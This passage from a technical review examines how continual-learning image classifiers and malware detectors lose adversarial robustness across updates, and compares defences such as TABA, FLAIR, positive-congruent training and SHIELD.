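| Both versions in full | Gaps, by direct search | 92–100% of images (Hao and colleagues) |
| The new version in full | Any weakness, and gaps by imitating the old version | 71–96% of images, for gaps (Hao and colleagues) |
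| Queries to the new version | Some weaknesses, old or new | 13% of malware files (Li and colleagues) |
| The old version in full | Mostly weaknesses that the new version inherited | 70% for FGSM from the first stage against iCaRL (Kim and Lee) |
| Inputs that failed before | Inputs that the update happens to let through | Nearly 4% of previously detected malware (from the rates of Ghiani and colleagues) |

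### Recently added classes as targets

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer may find it easiest to get when that answer is a recently added class. Task-recency bias raises the logits of new classes, which moves their boundaries towards the old classes. In the three-class example with C's weights at (0, 2), the input (1, 0) is 0.45 from the boundary with the new class C, but 1 from the boundary with the old class B.

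The available per-class evidence does not test this prediction. Khan and colleagues report that older tasks were more vulnerable than recent ones, and Mi and colleagues argue that images of new classes are easy to push into old classes early in a training stage, when the model has barely learned the new ones. Both findings are about which images are easy to attack, not which classes they end up in. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* compares target classes, but all of them come from the first training stage. Even among these, "bicycle" was a far easier target than "cloud", although the model had learned both at the same time.

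A direct test would attack images of old classes and record which wrong class the model gives each time an attack succeeds. After the last stage of Split-CIFAR100, ten of the 99 possible wrong classes are new, so about 10% of the errors would fall in new classes if all wrong answers were equally likely. A much higher share would support the prediction, provided that a model trained on all classes at once did not show the same preference. Repeating the test with the classes in a different order would separate the effect of a class being new from the effect of what it depicts.

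### Attacks on the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can influence where the boundaries go, and so doesn't need to search for gaps. Kang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models*, studied this threat for learners that receive only a few examples of each new class. They had a language model write attack programs and used reinforcement learning to train it to favour the most damaging ones. The programs poisoned the training data at each stage after the first.

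Poisoning reduced the final accuracy of the learner CLOSER on miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 53.33% to 7.96%. Most of the damage came at the first poisoned stage, where accuracy was 12.20% instead of 71.61%. Four other learners ended at 9–11% instead of 53–60%. The paper gives CLOSER's average accuracy under attack as 23.10% in the text and 17.13% in a table, but the accuracies for the individual stages match the table.

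Poisoning with FGSM or PGD perturbations did much less damage, leaving final accuracy at about 46%. Kang and colleagues argue that perturbations designed for one stage soon become obsolete because the decision boundaries keep moving. They did not test this explanation directly, because they did not compare old perturbations with fresh ones. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, another search for small perturbations, gave the same accuracy as each other at every stage, to two decimal places, so the three-point loss in those runs may have come from something the runs had in common rather than from either attack.

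The experiment strongly supports the first premise, but only for updates that an attacker has corrupted. It provides little evidence about the second, because the researchers did not perturb the test images and so did not look for weak points around them. The third premise would require access to the training data, which the attackers in the table do not have. The fourth premise has a different meaning here, because the experiment compares clean training with poisoned training, not an old version with a new one on the same adversarial example.

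### Whether the old version would have resisted

An early study by Khan and colleagues shows why the fourth premise needs a control. They used handwritten digits to attack seven methods in the task- and domain-incremental settings and iCaRL in the class-incremental setting. They concluded that an attacker could make a model misclassify any class as any other. But they published no comparison with earlier versions of the same models or with a jointly trained network, so their results cannot show that the updates caused the weakness. Their finding about older tasks has the same limitation, since those digits may have been easier to attack from the start.

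The numbers are also hard to interpret because the paper seems to report attack results in two ways. The captions describe the figures under attack as falls in accuracy. For iCaRL, which had an accuracy of 90.4%, the FGSM figure is 0.5%. A fall that small would mean the attack had failed, so 0.5% is presumably the accuracy that remained. In the task-incremental table, however, EWC's figure for the Carlini-Wagner attack is 98.5%, the same as its accuracy without an attack. This fits the paper's conclusion only if accuracy fell by that amount, to zero.

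For undefended models, the fourth premise nearly always fails in the strong sense. Mi and colleagues tested four replay methods on Split-CIFAR10, each with a small and a large buffer. In the class-incremental setting without adversarial training, final robust accuracy never exceeded 1.51%. Adding the robustness lost to forgetting back to the final accuracy gives an average robust accuracy on earlier stages of only about 4–14% at its best. PGD could therefore already cause errors on at least 86% of those images. An update could change which perturbations worked on most images, but at least one already worked before the update.

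A gap between versions can still help an attacker if the operator uses the old version as a check. Hao and colleagues describe companies that adapt one model to thousands of devices but validate and debug only the original. An image that fools only the version on a phone would look harmless when tested on the original. An operator who investigated errors in an updated model by running the previous version could also miss the attack.

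Adversarially trained learners have more robustness to lose. In Mi and colleagues' task-incremental experiment with 5,120 stored images, robust accuracy on earlier stages fell by 19.34 points, including at least 8.4 points on images that the final model still classified correctly when unperturbed. The rate of robustness negative flips cannot be lower than the net fall, so for at least 19% of the earlier stages' images, an earlier version of the model had resisted PGD but the final model did not. These images satisfy the fourth premise in the strong sense, as far as PGD can measure it. They also satisfy the third for an attacker with full access to the final model, because PGD found the perturbations.

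The 19% rate is well above the 2–6% that Angioni and colleagues found, but it covers up to four updates instead of one replacement. Some of these flips might have occurred without continual learning. None of the models that Angioni and colleagues compared had learned in stages, and Hao and colleagues created gaps by compressing a model without adding any classes. On ELSA, malware detectors trained on all the data still had about a third of the rate of ordinary negative flips seen in detectors trained on new apps alone.

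For adversarial robustness, the closest control is the jointly trained model, which ended 18 points above the continual learner in the same task-incremental test. Both models chose between only two classes for each image, so the number of classes cannot explain the gap. The gap is nearly as large as the 19-point loss, which suggests that training without most of the old data caused most of the net loss. This comparison does not show how many individual images would have lost robustness anyway, which would require counting robustness negative flips after full retraining as well.

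The claim therefore holds in a limited form. When an adversarially trained model learns in stages without most of its old data, an attacker with full access to the new version can fool it with perturbed versions of some old-class images that resisted the same attack before the update. There is much less evidence that an attacker with only the old version could find these weaknesses.

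## Training methods that limit the damage

Training methods can limit the loss of robustness by preserving something from the old model during an update. Depending on the method, they preserve a set of examples, the logits of old classes, the shape of the outputs around each image, the correct predictions or the weights. On Split-CIFAR10, the joint model of Mi and colleagues has almost 24 points higher robust accuracy than their adversarially trained learner with 5,120 stored images. The class-incremental methods tested on this benchmark have closed less than half of that gap.

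### Examples near the boundary

In 2023, Bai and colleagues proposed TABA (task-aware boundary augmentation), which creates artificial training images between old and new classes. It has four steps:

1. After each stage, store the images whose features lie closest to the average of their class.
2. During each pass through the training data, mark the images that the model misclassifies under attack. These are the boundary images.
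3. Pair a boundary image from an old class with one from a new class and mix both the pixels and the labels: x̄ = λx_old + (1 − λ)x_new and ȳ = λy_old + (1 − λ)y_new, with λ between 0.45 and 0.55.
4. Attack the mixed images and train on them too, with the same cross-entropy and distillation losses as for ordinary images.

In the three-class example with C's weights at (0, 2), mixing the old input (1, 0) and a new input (0, 1) in equal parts gives (0.5, 0.5), with a label that is half A and half C. The model's logits at this point are 0.5 for A and 1 for C. The loss for this label is lowest when A and C are equally probable, so training moves the boundary back towards the midpoint.

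Bai and colleagues compared TABA with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, in five stages with 2,000 stored images. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Training method | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with replay and distillation | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 |
| The same, with boundary images in the buffer | 66.52 | 36.91 | 10.88 |
| The same, with mixtures of any two images (Mixup) | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
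| TABA | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

TABA was more accurate than Mixup on unaltered images but not under AutoAttack. When the researchers changed Mixup into TABA one step at a time, mixing only boundary images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 20.36% to 15.45%. Pairing old images with new ones raised it only to 15.87%, and narrowing the range of the mixing weight λ produced most of the recovery.

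Mi and colleagues prefer to store images that resist attack. They run a ten-step PGD attack on each image, count the steps at which it succeeds, and fill the buffer with a random sample of the images whose count is below five. Counting adds almost no computation, because adversarial training runs the attack anyway. They argue that easily attacked images represent their class badly, because they are often outliers to which the boundary has overfitted.

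This is largely consistent with TABA on which images to store, although the two papers seem to contradict each other. TABA's buffer holds typical images, and Bai and colleagues found that adding boundary images to it reduced accuracy under AutoAttack, including on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 9.99% to 6.51%. A stored image has to represent its class through all later stages, during which the boundary beside it may move away. TABA chooses images for mixing again at every pass, so they only have to be near the current boundary.

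The papers differ on which images should get extra weight during training, and neither tested the other's rule. The choice may have little effect. In a test with 200 stored images, selecting resistant ones raised robust accuracy only from 18.58% to 19.81%. Forgetting on unaltered images fell from 21.76 to 10.29 points, but final accuracy on them stayed about the same, so the model had probably learned each stage less well and had less to forget.

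### Logits of the old classes

The larger part of the improvement that Mi and colleagues achieved came from adjusting the logits. Adversarial training on new images pushes the old classes' logits down, and their correction weakens that push. Before computing the loss, it replaces each logit zᵢ with zᵢ − vᵢ, where

vᵢ = −log(nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ) − αᵢ.

Here nᵢ is the number of training images of class i and αᵢ is an adjustable constant. Rare classes get a larger deduction.

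In the last stage of Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, each old class has about 25 images and each new class has 5,000. Leaving α aside, the loss therefore deducts log 200, or about 5.3, more from an old logit than from a new one. In the three-class example with C's weights at (0, 1), a new image with features (0, 1) pushes each old logit down with a strength of 0.21 without the deduction. With it, the push falls to 0.002 because the loss assigns the old classes almost no probability. On the stored old input (1, 0), the downward push on C grows from 0.24 to 0.98. The model can reduce the loss on stored images only by giving old classes a lead of well over 5.3 logits, although a large lead doesn't guarantee a large margin.

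The network has outputs for all classes from the start, including classes it hasn't learned yet. If the correction changed only the old and current classes, it would increase the push against the future ones, so the method gives future classes the average deduction of the classes seen so far. In the test with 200 stored images, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 37.45% to 43.34% but hardly changed robust accuracy.

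The table shows the combined effect of the logit correction and the choice of stored images on ordinary adversarial training. Robustness forgetting is in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages of all test images classified correctly:

| Stored images | Training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Robustness forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Uncorrected | 28.18 | 17.86 | 16.94 | 69.58 |
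| 200 | Corrected | 35.68 | 18.40 | 18.16 | 67.85 |
| 5,120 | Uncorrected | 61.88 | 27.28 | 26.69 | 41.66 |
| 5,120 | Corrected | 64.34 | 31.31 | 30.49 | 20.46 |

With the small buffer, the corrections mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images. With the large buffer, they halved robustness forgetting but left robust accuracy almost 20 points below the joint model's. In the task-incremental setting with 5,120 stored images, they also reduced robustness forgetting from 19.34 to 13.27 points, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 91%.

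The replay method X-DER completely shields old-class logits from new images, which is equivalent to an infinite deduction for old classes on new data. Mi and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from learning new classes properly. When they added their own corrections to X-DER, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 34.04% to 43.25%, but robust accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

FLAIR, the method of Cho and colleagues, separates old logits from new ones instead. Each class has its own yes-or-no loss. The labels train only the new classes' outputs, and distillation trains the old classes' outputs to match those of the previous version:

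loss = BCE(new outputs at x + δ, labels) + α · BCE(old outputs at x + δ, previous version's outputs at x + δ),

where BCE is binary cross-entropy and δ is the attack's perturbation. As in LwF-MC, the separation avoids the conflict between learning and distillation, but FLAIR distils on attacked images rather than unaltered ones.

Separation does not keep the outputs for new classes low on old images. A replay buffer helps, because every stored image serves as a negative example for all the new classes.

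### The shape of the outputs around an image

FLAIR also tries to preserve the flatness that adversarial training produces. Instead of computing gradients and Hessians for every image, it compares how much the output changes under attack. For an image x and a perturbation δ, let

Δf = f(x + δ) − f(x).

FLAIR adds a penalty on the difference between Δf_new and Δf_old. In the Taylor approximation behind gradient and Hessian forgetting, subtracting f(x) removes the constant term, so the difference between the two versions is

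Δf_new − Δf_old ≈ (∇f_new − ∇f_old)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(H_new − H_old)δ.

If two versions have the same gradient and Hessian at x, this difference is zero. Conversely, if the difference is zero for every small δ, the versions must have the same gradient and Hessian at x. Halving δ halves the gradient term but quarters the Hessian term, so the two terms cannot cancel at every size, and each must be zero.

In practice, FLAIR uses one perturbation per image at each training step, so a difference in curvature can cancel a difference in slope between the old and new models. Suppose the old model has a slope of 1 and no curvature, and the new model has a slope of 0.8 and a curvature of 0.8. For a perturbation of size 0.5, the old output changes by 0.5 and the new output by 0.4 + 0.1, which is also 0.5. The penalty is zero although the slopes differ. Generating new attacks at each pass makes such coincidences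 less likely to last, but the penalty still tests only the directions of those attacks.

The penalty also does not constrain the level of the output, since f(x) cancels. The distillation loss constrains it by holding the output at x + δ fixed. If f(x + δ) and its difference from f(x) both stay the same, so does f(x).

Without a replay buffer, FLAIR can compare the two versions of the model only on new images, but its penalty still helped on old ones. In a Split-CIFAR10 test without stored images, adding the penalty reduced gradient forgetting on the earlier stages' test images from 0.964 to 0.582 and Hessian forgetting from 1.139 to 0.665. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 15.84% to 17.02%.

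FLAIR+ adds stronger data augmentation, which applies a wider range of automatic changes to the training images. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack further, to 20.46%, so augmentation contributed more than preserving flatness did. Cho and colleagues reason that augmentation helps because adversarial training needs a lot of data and a continual learner has little for its old classes.

With 2,000 stored images, they obtained these results on Split-CIFAR10. A robust backward transfer (R-BWT) closer to zero means that earlier stages lost less robustness:

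| Training method | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack (%) | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73 | 23.86 | −59.35 |
| TABA, as rebuilt by Cho and colleagues | 59.94 | 24.18 | −18.75 |
| Adversarial distillation without separated logits (I-AdaAD) | 52.06 | 27.10 | −56.16 |
| FLAIR | 63.81 | 27.65 | −12.08 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29 | 30.06 | −12.49 |

FLAIR+ had the highest robust accuracy, but it was the only method that used the stronger augmentation. FLAIR, which didn't use it, beat the best existing method by only about half a point under AutoAttack. The difference in R-BWT was much larger. FLAIR kept most of its robustness on earlier stages, whereas I-AdaAD lost most of its own, so much of I-AdaAD's total must have come from the newest classes. On Split-CIFAR100, FLAIR had a clear lead even without the extra augmentation, although its robust accuracy was still low, at 13.45%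 under AutoAttack compared with 8.68% for the best existing method.

FLAIR requires a copy of the previous model and that model's outputs for each image, both unaltered and attacked. This adds little computation to the ten attack steps that adversarial training already takes. FLAIR+ reached about the same accuracy under AutoAttack with 2,000 stored images as Mi and colleagues did with 5,120, although this comparison is rough because the training set-ups differ.

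### Predictions that were already correct

All of these methods try to improve average accuracy. Positive-congruent training (PCT), which Yan and colleagues designed to prevent negative flips, pays special attention to images that the old version classified correctly. It adds this penalty for each training example:

λ (α + β · 1[old(x) = y]) · ½‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖².

The constant α applies to every example, and β adds weight where the old version was right.

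Ghiani and colleagues added PCT to continual malware detectors, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Outputs therefore had a weight of 1.5 where the old version was right and 1 where it was wrong, so the penalty also preserved some mistakes. The table shows the effect on training with new apps only and on A-GEM, which uses stored apps to keep new training from interfering with old knowledge. Flips are negative flips on malware, and all figures are percentages:

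| Training method | ELSA flips | ELSA malware detected | TESSERACT flips | TESSERACT malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17 | 84.00 | 2.92 | 84.89 |
| New apps only, with PCT | 1.05 | 83.68 | 1.75 | 81.30 |
| A-GEM | 3.46 | 83.49 | 2.83 | 85.06 |
| A-GEM with PCT | 1.76 | 81.96 | 2.51 | 78.04 |
| All apps so far | 1.16 | 87.08 | 0.54 | 92.28 |

PCT roughly halved the flips in many of these tests. On ELSA, training with PCT on only the new apps produced about as few flips as training on all the apps so far. PCT also lowered detection, slightly on ELSA but by as much as seven points for A-GEM on TESSERACT. There, it prevented few flips and made the detector miss much more malware. When the detectors had to tell malware families apart, PCT reduced flips and improved accuracy. With SI, a weight-penalty method, it cut the flip rate from 9.76% to 7.42% and raised accuracy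 from 72.46% to 78.12%.

The result was very different when Angioni and colleagues applied PCT to robust image classifiers. They took the ten replacements with the most robustness negative flips among those in which the new model was both more accurate and more robust. They then fine-tuned each new model for 12 passes through the data with PCT and with two adversarial variants. PCAT applies the PCT loss to attacked images. RCAT (robustness-congruent adversarial training) uses

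γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · ½‖f(x′) − f_src(x′)‖² + β · 1[old(x′) = y] · ½‖f(x′) − f_old(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the attacked image, f_src is the new model before fine-tuning, and the three weights add up to 1. RCAT follows the better new model everywhere and follows the old model only where it withstood the attack. In PCAT, the old model is the only reference.

These are the average changes compared with installing the new model without fine-tuning, in percentage points. Negative values are improvements:

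| Fine-tuning method | Error on unaltered images | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| PCAT | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

PCT performed best on the measure it was designed to improve, but it had by far the worst results under attack. In one replacement, it raised the robust error from 40.65% to 84.05%. PCT trains only on unaltered images, and its penalty fixes the outputs for those images while leaving the outputs for nearby images free to change. Fine-tuning can then remove the robustness gained from adversarial training. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning on unaltered images without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the damage the penalty caused.

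Ghiani and colleagues tested only unaltered apps, so their results do not contradict the image results. The image results are still a reason to test PCT on modified malware before relying on it.

RCAT avoided most of the harm but barely reduced robustness negative flips. The average rate before fine-tuning was about 4.9%, and RCAT lowered it by 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four of the 2,000 test images. The rate fell in seven of the ten replacements and rose in three, in one case from 4% to 5%. RCAT more clearly reduced ordinary negative flips, by one percentage point, with almost no loss of robustness.

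Angioni and colleagues also proved that, under a limit on regressions, the learned model's error approaches that of the best model that respects the limit as the training set grows, at the usual rate of 1/√n for n examples. The proof assumes that all examples come from one unchanging distribution and that the old model is independent of the training set. Training in stages violates the first assumption, and also the second if the buffer holds examples that the old version trained on. RCAT also needs a better model to start from, which a continual learner would have to train first. The researchers used single-step attacks during fine-tuning to reduce computation.

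### Weight directions and guaranteed bounds

Double gradient projection, from Ru and colleagues, removes the part of each weight update that would change the outputs or slopes at old examples. Preserving both exactly can be very restrictive. In a single linear layer, the weights are the slopes, so keeping every slope fixed would prevent any weight from changing. Deep networks leave more room for updates, and the method protects only the most important directions.

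*SHIELD* combines separate weights for each stage with training on guaranteed bounds. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, generates a classifier for each stage. A penalty discourages changes to earlier stages' classifiers, so later training should barely move their boundaries.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic. Starting from the full range of values that an L∞ attacker could give each input, each layer calculates the lowest and highest values it could output. For the input (1, 0) in the three-class example, with C's weights at (0, 2) and a budget of 0.3, the first coordinate can lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 and the second from −0.3 to 0.3. A's logit is then at least 0.7, C's is at most 0.6, and B's is at most −0.7, so no attack within the budget can change the prediction. In deep networks, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones,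 so a robust image may fail the test.

*SHIELD* trains on the worst case within these ranges as well as on the ordinary loss. Wide ranges can destabilise early training, so the budget starts at zero and grows to its full size by the midpoint. The following results are for Split-CIFAR100 in ten stages, as percentages of images classified correctly. GPM is a projection method that protects only the outputs for old examples:

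| Method | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 58.2 | 53.7 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
| Double gradient projection | 67.2 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 36.6 |
| *SHIELD* | 59.36 | 47.71 | 54.53 | 54.55 |

*SHIELD* scored 18 points higher than double gradient projection under AutoAttack but about eight points lower on unaltered images. It had 5.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 5.5 million. Protecting slopes as well as outputs added about two points under AutoAttack here, but 11 points on a test with scrambled handwritten digits.

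The attack results for *SHIELD* need some caution. FGSM did more damage than PGD or AutoAttack, which a single-step attack should not do with the same budget, so the attacks probably had different budgets. Training used a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, and the scores measure resistance to particular attacks, not the share of images with a robustness guarantee. They also aren't comparable with FLAIR's class-incremental results, because this test is task-incremental, with a separate classifier for each stage.

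### Updates for new kinds of attack

An update can reduce robustness even when the classes and training images stay the same. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns about new kinds of attack one at a time and fine-tunes the model against each.

They link the difference in robustness between two attacks to how far each attack can move the logits. Let x₁ and x₂ be the results of the two attacks on an image x, and let h(x) be its vector of logits. If the loss changes by at most M for each unit of distance between logit vectors, then

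loss(x₁) − loss(x₂) ≤ M‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ M(‖h(x₁) − h(x)‖ + ‖h(x₂) − h(x)‖).

The last step follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance between the two attacked images is at most the sum of their distances from the original. Averaging over n images and adding a sampling error that shrinks with 1/√n gives the theorem. It requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is not bounded in general. The plain error rate is bounded but jumps at the decision boundary, so it doesn't satisfy the condition on M. The theorem also limits only the difference between attacks, which would be zero for a useless model that gives every image the same logits.

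The theorem suggests penalising the farthest an attack can move the logits from their values on the unaltered image. FLAIR is instead designed to keep the change in output the same from version to version, whether it is large or small.

Dai and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with four attacks in sequence: L2 perturbations, StAdv, which distorts an image's geometry, L∞ perturbations and ReColor, which shifts its colours. In the runs below, each fine-tuning used only the newest attack. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent:

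| Latest attack in training | L2, no penalty | L2, with penalty | StAdv, no penalty | StAdv, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.70 | 69.84 | 2.08 | 48.23 |
| StAdv | 45.45 | 62.22 | 54.50 | 61.50 |
| L∞ | 70.53 | 69.15 | 11.17 | 47.33 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 61.58 | 3.93 | 25.77 |

Without the penalty, training against StAdv lowered L2 robustness by 24 points, and training against L∞ attacks then lowered StAdv robustness by 43 points. L2 robustness returned after the L∞ stage, probably because L2 and L∞ attacks are similar, although that stage included no L2 attacks. The penalty made these drops much smaller, but StAdv accuracy still fell by more than half over the last two updates.

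Continuing to train against old attacks helped more. When the researchers sampled from all known attacks, favoring those that caused more errors, the final model withstood all four attacks on 29.44% of images without the penalty and 34.92% with it. Using the worst known attack for each image reached 36.02% without the penalty, but the last update took 8.45 hours instead of 3.35. Training from scratch against the worst of the four attacks reached 37.44% in 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole sequence with the penalty. Training from scratch also outperformed fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

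Using random noise instead of the attack in the penalty takes less computation. When Dai and colleagues did this in the initial training, it improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but during fine-tuning it often reduced robustness to the attacks the model was supposed to withstand.

A defender may have only a few examples of a new attack. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with three components. A margin loss pushes unaltered images away from the decision boundaries. A mixture of Gaussian distributions describes the features of earlier attacked images, so the model can replay artificial features instead of stored examples. A balanced loss keeps any one attack from dominating the updates.

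The *Supplementary Materials* to that paper report results for a sequence of five attacks on ImageNet. The method reached 30.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and 62.18% on unaltered images, compared with 25.94% and 51.14% for SSEAT, the best existing method in the test. *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026) reports a separate comparison in which the older methods have the same pretrained starting point as the new one. There, the new method's lead over SSEAT was only 1.67 points under AutoAttack but remained at 11 points on unaltered images. The methods required practically the same amount of computation.

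Some of the attack figures are hard to accept. In a test of different attack strengths, the method classified 55.78% of images correctly under PGD with a budget of 16/255 but only 27.66% with 8/255, and accuracy was higher with 50 attack steps than with 20. Stronger attacks should lower accuracy, and swapped labels could explain why they appear to raise it here. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 70.77% under AutoAttack with ten examples per class, 20 points higher than the joint model of Mi and colleagues reached under PGD. A small attack budget could explain this result, as could test attacks that the researchers did not recompute for the final model.

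### Training attacks can go stale

Adversarial training needs attacked examples, and their value depends on which version of the model the attack used. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a learner that trains on each example once and stores none. Fuzzy ARTMAP represents each class by one or more boxes in input space. A new example can enlarge an existing box or create another, so the decision boundaries keep moving during training.

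The researchers compared two ways to make the training attacks. Offline generation runs every attack against one fixed snapshot of the model. Online generation runs each attack against the model as it stands just before it learns from that example:

offline: x′ₜ = attack(f_ref, xₜ, yₜ); online: x′ₜ = attack(fₜ₋₁, xₜ, yₜ).

The three-class example shows why adversarial examples made against an old version of the model can be of little use for training the current one. Against the version with only A and B, the best perturbation of length 0.5 moves the input (1, 0) towards B, to (0.5, 0). After the model has learned C and its weights have doubled, it still classifies (0.5, 0) as A, with a score 0.5 higher than C's. Training on that point teaches the model little about its new weak point, which is towards C, at about (0.78, 0.45).

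Cairns and colleagues tested the learners on four collections of small images of digits, letters and clothing. White-box attacks on undefended models succeeded 89–100% of the time. Offline adversarial training could look strong against attacks generated using other models but failed against white-box attacks on the final model, so the ranking of defences could reverse depending on which attacks were used. The most robust training method without replay had two phases and trained selectively on attacked examples.

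Fuzzy ARTMAP differs greatly from a deep network, so these results do not show how quickly attacks lose effectiveness in methods such as FLAIR, which already recompute their training attacks as the model changes. The selection rule of Mi and colleagues may be more affected by this problem, because an image that resists attack when it enters the buffer may lie close to a boundary several stages later. Retesting the stored images after each update would show whether they still meet the rule.
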